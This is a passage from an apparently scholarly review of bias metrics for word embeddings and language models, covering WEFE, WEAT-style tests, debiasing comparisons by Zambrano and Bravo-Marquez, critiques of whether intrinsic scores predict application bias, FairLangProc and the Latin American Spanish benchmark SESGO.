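| WEAT effect size | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| RND | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| RNSB | 0.043 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 1.97 |
| RIPA | 0.085 | 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

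The algorithms became more alike on WEAT and its effect size, largely because Double Hard Debias now treated the same words as the others. They became less alike on RND and RIPA relative to the size of their effects. The same ratio also rose for RNSB, but it means little there because the average change is so close to zero. ECT has no useful ratio because Half Sibling Regression made it worse while the other algorithms improved it, leaving an average change of almost zero.

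The headline average hides this difference because it combines metrics with different scales, the problem WEFE's rankings were meant to solve. WEAT and its effect size account for more than 60% of the published fall.

Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez also tested each control separately. The average spread was 0.092 with standard word lists, 0.120 with no overlap and 0.155 with restored lengths, and none of these differed significantly from the original 0.162. The 0.155 figure seems to contain a mistake. Restoring lengths can't affect the WEAT effect size, and the four WEAT changes are the same as before, but the paper gives their spread as 0.344 when it should be 0.200. Correcting this lowers the average to 0.131.

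With only six metrics, these tests could easily miss a real effect. For instance, restoring the lengths removed 85% of Hard Debias's improvement on RNSB, but the test for restoring lengths gave a p-value of 0.92. Individual results like this one therefore support the paper's argument that all three controls are worth having better than the average spread does.

The results also depend on how vector length is controlled. In another version of the experiment, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez normalised the model before applying each algorithm instead of restoring the lengths afterwards. The average spread was 0.061, with a p-value of 0.08. Half Sibling Regression, which had been the best algorithm on RIPA, came last on all six metrics, and its reduction in WEAT fell from 0.236 to 0.013. They prefer restoring the lengths because this keeps the information the lengths carry.

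### Varying the words and the settings

*Unpacking Bias* tested only one way of dividing the 24 pairs, and with a different division, different algorithms might have performed best. The algorithms also have hyper-parameters, settings that a researcher chooses before training, and a poor choice could make a good algorithm look bad. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez (2024), in *Optimization of Bias Mitigation in Word Embeddings*, dealt with both problems by using nested cross-validation, a procedure from machine learning.

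Cross-validation divides the words into several parts, or folds. The researcher trains the algorithm on all but one fold, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test. In the nested version, a second round of cross-validation within the training words selects the hyper-parameters. The test words therefore play no part in training or tuning, and the comparison is fair because each algorithm has been tuned.

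The paper tests for significance with a corrected paired t-test. The ordinary test assumes that the folds give independent results, but their training sets share most of their words, so it produces too many significant differences. The usual correction for k folds multiplies the variance of the differences by 1/k + (test size / training size) instead of 1/k. With ten folds, this makes the t-statistic about 30% smaller.

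Under this procedure, many of the recent algorithms showed no statistically significant improvement over Hard Debias. *Towards fairer word embeddings* (2024), Zambrano's master's thesis supervised by Bravo-Marquez, covers both lines of work and reports more strongly that none of the algorithms was significantly better than Hard Debias. This does not prove that they are equally good, because a cautious test on short lists of gendered words could miss a modest improvement, but anyone who claims one now needs to provide evidence for it.

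Such claims are common. *Double-Hard Debias* (2020), for example, reported that its algorithm reduced gender bias more than Hard Debias while preserving the meaning of words. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez say that as a problem in language processing becomes popular, many papers claim their own method is the best, and the differences tend to fade when someone tests the methods under equal conditions. They cite a 2018 study by Gábor Melis and colleagues that found this for neural language models.

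Independent work supports this. *Comparing Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embedding* (2023) tested several algorithms on GloVe, including Half Sibling Regression and Repulsion Attraction Neutralization. All improved on the original model, but none was best in every analysis, and none completely removed gender information from neutral words.

None of the six metrics in *Unpacking Bias* measures clustering, which leaves an important gap in the case against the newer algorithms. *Double-Hard Debias* based part of its claim on the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had criticised in Hard Debias, and its algorithm did better on that test. *Unpacking Bias* therefore can't settle whether the newer algorithm improves on Hard Debias in that respect.

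Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez treated gender as binary to follow earlier studies, but say this approach needs revision. *Unpacking Bias* covers only one English embedding model and one kind of bias, and they hope to extend the method to other languages, other biases and large language models.

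## Whether the scores predict harm and apply to language models

The most serious objection to standardising bias metrics is that shared word lists and fair test conditions make scores comparable without making them valid. Two research teams could follow the same procedure and get the same number without learning whether an embedding will lead to anyone being treated unfairly.

The metrics in WEFE are intrinsic, meaning they measure bias in a model's vectors. Extrinsic metrics measure unequal results in an application, such as a hiring system that rejects more qualified women than qualified men. In the 2020 case study, Badilla and colleagues compared their bias rankings only with a benchmark of embedding quality, not with extrinsic metrics. That benchmark doesn't measure who is harmed when an application uses an embedding.

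### Testing WEAT against two applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts bias in applications. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed that it does, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences.

Their first application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer, but a biased system may choose the nurse. The second was hate speech detection in English and Spanish. For each application, they measured the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds).

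Each experiment began with a word2vec or fastText embedding. The researchers measured its WEAT effect size, trained the application on it and measured the gaps. They then increased or reduced the embedding's bias and repeated the measurements. In some cases they removed up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted the stereotypes. In others they used Attract-Repel, an algorithm that pulls some words together in a finished embedding and pushes others apart. They avoided methods like Hard Debias because they expected these to change WEAT scores without changing the application.

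Across hundreds of trained models, they found no correlation that held in all conditions:

| Application | Bias | WEAT and the precision gap | WEAT and the recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English | gender | moderate positive for word2vec, none for fastText | moderate positive for word2vec, none for fastText |
| Hate speech, English | gender | none | positive with Attract-Repel, negative with altered training text |
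| Hate speech, Spanish | gender | moderate negative for fastText only | none |
| Hate speech, Spanish | against migrants | negative for word2vec only, in some conditions | positive for fastText with altered training text only |

On coreference, WEAT worked for only one of the two embedding algorithms, even though it should do best there because both tests use words about careers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText is harder to predict because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments the word shares with others, so changing one word affects many more.

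The choice of algorithm also reversed the direction of bias in English hate speech detection. Before any changes to the embeddings, precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence, since some of the correlations were positive. The study also tested only the WEAT effect size, so RND or RNSB might do better. Some of the word lists were a poor match for the application. The English WEAT tests contrast careers with family, and maths or science with the arts, which has little obvious connection with abuse on Twitter. The Spanish test for bias against migrants used first names that people in a study had considered upper or lower class, on the assumption that class is associated with migrant status. If that assumption is wrong, the list may explain the missing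 correlation.

*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) dealt with this mismatch by taking the test words from the applications' own datasets. It reported that intrinsic scores had moderate to high correlations with some extrinsic metrics and little or no correlation with others. Better word lists therefore help, but they don't make intrinsic scores a reliable predictor of bias in applications.

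Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that researchers must either find a combination of word lists, embedding and application for which WEAT is predictive, or test the application directly. They still accept WEAT as a way to describe bias in human texts, so their objection doesn't affect historical work like that of Garg and colleagues.

Grammatical gender caused another problem in Spanish that standard English lists would never reveal. An earlier Spanish version of WEAT was a literal translation, and nearly all its nouns for both science and art were feminine, such as "ciencia" and "escultura". Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the results were misleading. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of the nouns with words that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica". Simply translating a shared set of queries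 into every language would spread this kind of error.

### What a cosine score can miss

Other critics object to the formulas themselves. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that WEAT can underestimate bias and that its results are not comparable between embeddings. The second criticism matters more for WEFE, which exists to compare embeddings. It applies most clearly to the effect size, which stayed at its maximum of 2 in the earlier four-word example even after the bias had almost disappeared.

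Schröder and colleagues also use a distinction between stereotype and skew. An embedding has a stereotype if it links some neutral words with men and others with women, and a skew if neutral words on average lean towards the same gender. The four-word example shows why this matters. Suppose that "he" stays at 0 degrees and "she" at 90, but "physics" and "poetry" both move to 20 degrees. Both are now much closer to "he", yet WEAT is 0, because neither gender favours one of the two words over the other. RND for each word is:

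‖she − word‖ − ‖he − word‖ = 1.15 − 0.35 = 0.80

In the original example, WEAT was 0.73 and RND had a magnitude of 0.48 for each word. The skewed embedding is therefore less biased than the original according to WEAT but more biased according to RND. Both results are correct because the metrics measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement in WEFE's rankings.

This is an example of a wider problem. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues quote a 2020 survey in which Su Lin Blodgett and others called work on bias in language processing "rife with unstated assumptions". If researchers don't state what they mean by bias or whom it harms, nobody can decide whether WEAT or RND is the right choice, even by running both in the same library.

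Schröder and colleagues still want to keep cosine scores, because some applications, such as document clustering, use cosine similarity directly, and because an extrinsic test can confuse bias in the embedding with bias that the application adds. They propose a new metric, SAME, and test it by retraining a language model on deliberately biased text, so that they know in advance what the metric should detect. This is a useful check on validity that doesn't depend on any one application.

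One can infer a reasonable reply to these critics from WEFE's approach. Researchers must run metrics on the same words and models before they can find out that two disagree or that one fails to predict harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to standardise their own inputs to get their result. A researcher could also check whether recall gaps match the bias ranks in WEFE's table.

The reply justifies using WEFE to study metrics, but not to choose an embedding for a hiring system, which would require evidence that WEFE's rankings predict unfair hiring. A convenient library could even make matters worse if people take a low score as proof of fairness.

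### When a word has more than one vector

WEFE looks up one vector per word, but newer models compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in. Bravo Márquez illustrates the difference in *Un recorrido por los modelos de lenguaje*, a 2023 article on the history of language models, with the Spanish word "banco", which means "bench" in "Me senté en el banco a esperarte" (I sat on the bench to wait for you) and "bank" in "La fila del banco está muy larga" (the queue at the bank is very long). A fixed embedding has a single vector for both meanings. ELMo, a language model from 2018, uses the whole sentence to produce a different vector for each use. BERT, a later and widely used model, does the same with a design called the transformer.

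To apply WEAT to such a model, researchers have to choose a sentence for the word and a vector to take from the model. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from 2019, puts each test word into a plain sentence such as "This is the ___" and compares the resulting vectors as WEAT does. For BERT, it uses the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence to represent the whole sentence.

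In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) examined how much these choices matter. They drew 20 random sets of ten occupations for each gender and measured their bias with different sentences. If the sentences added no meaning of their own, the scores should have risen and fallen together, but often they didn't. Scores from "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a correlation of −0.07.

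The results were steadier when Delobelle and colleagues used the vector of the word itself. The correlation for the same two sentences rose to 0.47, and the correlation between "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" rose from 0.55 to 0.97. Some pairs of sentences still had almost no correlation, so using the word's own vector solves only part of the problem.

They also measured how much each sentence changed the model's predictions for a missing word. The supposedly neutral sentences generally changed the predictions less than two sentences that mentioned an engineer or a nurse. But for gendered words, which are the ones that matter in a test of gender bias, one of the "neutral" sentences changed the predictions more than the sentence about a nurse did (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.83, compared with 0.72).

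Some measures avoid vectors and use the model's predictions instead. The log probability bias score (LPBS) hides the first word of a sentence such as "___ is an engineer" and compares how likely the model thinks "he" and "she" are. It corrects for each word's prior, the probability that the model gives it when the occupation is also hidden:

LPBS = ln(p(he) / prior(he)) − ln(p(she) / prior(she))

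Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20, with priors of 0.50 and 0.25. "He" is three times as likely as "she", but dividing each probability by its prior reduces the ratio to 1.5, which gives an LPBS of 0.41. Whether this correction is right depends on what counts as bias. In a separate study of a Dutch model, Delobelle and other co-authors treated a general preference for male pronouns, which LPBS removes, as evidence of bias.

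Delobelle and colleagues compared five intrinsic measures with an extrinsic one, BiasInBios, across five language models. BiasInBios tests whether a model identifies people's occupations from their biographies equally well for men and women. The correlations with BiasInBios were −0.80 for a variant of SEAT that uses the word's own vector, −0.74 for SEAT, −0.53 and −0.35 for two other measures, and 0.47 for LPBS.

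The paper says to expect negative correlations because a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. This is hard to follow, since a higher SEAT score also normally means more stereotyping. Taken at face value, the correlations mean that models that scored worse on SEAT treated men and women more equally. But with five models, a correlation must be about 0.88 or larger in size to be significant, and none of these is. The results are too weak to support the paper's suggestion that the SEAT variant is a good guide to extrinsic bias. Its advice to test applications as well is safer.

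WEFE's metrics can't run on a model that generates text if the company offers access to its answers but not to its vectors, as may happen. The 2026 study by Guey and colleagues found that tests of the answers don't agree well either.

### A common library for newer models

Researchers have nevertheless extended the argument for shared software to language models. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) complain in *FairLangProc* that researchers have proposed many methods for these models, but their code is scattered or was never released. Bravo-Marquez and his co-authors made much the same complaint about embeddings when they presented WEFE. FairLangProc is a Python package that gives access to 13 bias datasets and a range of mitigation methods. Its metrics cover vectors, word probabilities and generated text, so its scope is much wider than WEFE's.

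Users of a common interface still have to make the choices that Delobelle and colleagues found important. In FairLangProc's version of WEAT, users must decide which vector to take from the model. The example for BERT takes the vector at the start of the sentence, which was the less stable option in the earlier study.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues tested the package by training BERT on nine language tasks, with and without eight mitigation methods. They measured bias with the WEAT effect size for gender, maths and the arts. The average was 0.244 without mitigation and between 0.044 and 0.127 with it (one of the averages is printed with the wrong sign in the paper). They conclude that the methods generally reduce bias, and they describe EAR, which had an average of 0.049, as especially appealing.

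That average is misleading because positive and negative scores cancel out. EAR's scores range from 0.349 to −0.762, and their absolute values average 0.247, slightly worse than with no mitigation. WEFE's rule for combining scores is meant to prevent this mistake. EAR ranks last of the eight methods by average absolute value, while selective unfreezing, which retrains only part of the model, ranks first on either average.

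The scores also varied widely by task, from 0.005 to 0.704 without mitigation. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say firmer conclusions would need repeated runs with different random starting points. The experiment shows that the package makes comparisons easy, but it does not yet show which method works.

### A test in Latin American Spanish

In *SESGO* (Spanish for "bias"), Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025) present a test written for one region, Latin America. It has 4,156 prompts on gender, race, social class and migration, many based on Latin American sayings or on hostile remarks about migrants on social media. The test needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial chatbots.

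Each prompt describes a situation and asks the model to choose between two people or groups, or to answer that it can't tell. One prompt, for example, involves a Black player, a white player and a saying about laziness. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to decide, so the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds the missing facts. The questions also come in negative and positive forms, to check whether a model favours one group whatever the question.

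The score combines accuracy with the direction of the errors:

bias score = ± √( (1 − accuracy)² + (F(Target) − F(Other))² )

F(Target) is the share of answers whose errors harm the marginalised group, and F(Other) is the share whose errors harm the other group. The sign shows which group the errors harm more, and 0 is ideal.

Robles and colleagues tested six models, and all six had their worst score on migration when the prompts were ambiguous. Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 0.993 on migration and 0.510 on gender. All the migration prompts were new, because the nationality prompts in BBQ, the English test that SESGO builds on, reflect stereotypes from the United States. A translation of BBQ would therefore have missed the worst results, which is good evidence that local tests are worth writing.

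The evidence on language itself is more mixed. The paper concludes that methods for reducing bias in English don't transfer well to Spanish. When the models answered the same ambiguous prompts in both languages, four of the six scored worse in Spanish (the count is four in the appendix but three in the main text). When the prompts included the missing facts, all six scored worse in English.

The bias score also depends heavily on accuracy. On the ambiguous prompts that exist in both languages, Llama 3.1 Instruct was right 44.9% of the time in Spanish and had an error gap of 0.158, for a bias score of 0.573. With no gap, it would still have scored 0.551. On the prompts with full information, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored −0.229 in Spanish, but nearly all of that came from ordinary mistakes. Its error gap was only −0.012, so the score overstates its bias against the more privileged groups. Accuracy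 and the error gap are more informative as separate figures.

Like WEFE's queries, SESGO's prompts depend on what its authors chose to include. They acknowledge that expert reviews or user studies could check whether the prompts are representative. The scores also come from models that are no longer current.

### Bravo-Marquez on language models

Bravo-Marquez has written little about bias metrics on his own. In his 2023 article, he warns that large language models can worsen the biases in their training data and so spread prejudice about gender, race and sexual orientation. He also notes that a model trained only to predict words may produce hate speech or prejudiced answers. He describes further training on ratings from human evaluators as one solution, but doesn't discuss how to measure bias in these models.

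Bravo-Márquez and Jocelyn Dunstan, a colleague at the University of Chile, discuss WEFE more directly in *Procesamiento de Lenguaje Natural*. They describe its main feature as standardising existing efforts in a common framework. They also say it can measure and reduce bias in the pretrained models they mentioned earlier, which include word2vec, BERT and GPT-3. This claim is too broad, because WEFE's metrics need a fixed vector for each word.

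ANID lists his October 2020 talk "Sesgo en Word Embeddings" (Bias in Word Embeddings). He gave another, "Tackling Fairness, Change and Polysemy in Word Embeddings", three times between December 2021 and July 2022, once at Imperial College London. Polysemy means a word has several meanings, as "banco" does. Most of his listed talks since 2023 are about language models, including one on how people use and evaluate them.

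In 2024, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez spoke of extending their work to large language models, but the 2025 paper by Badilla and colleagues still presents WEFE as a library for word embeddings.
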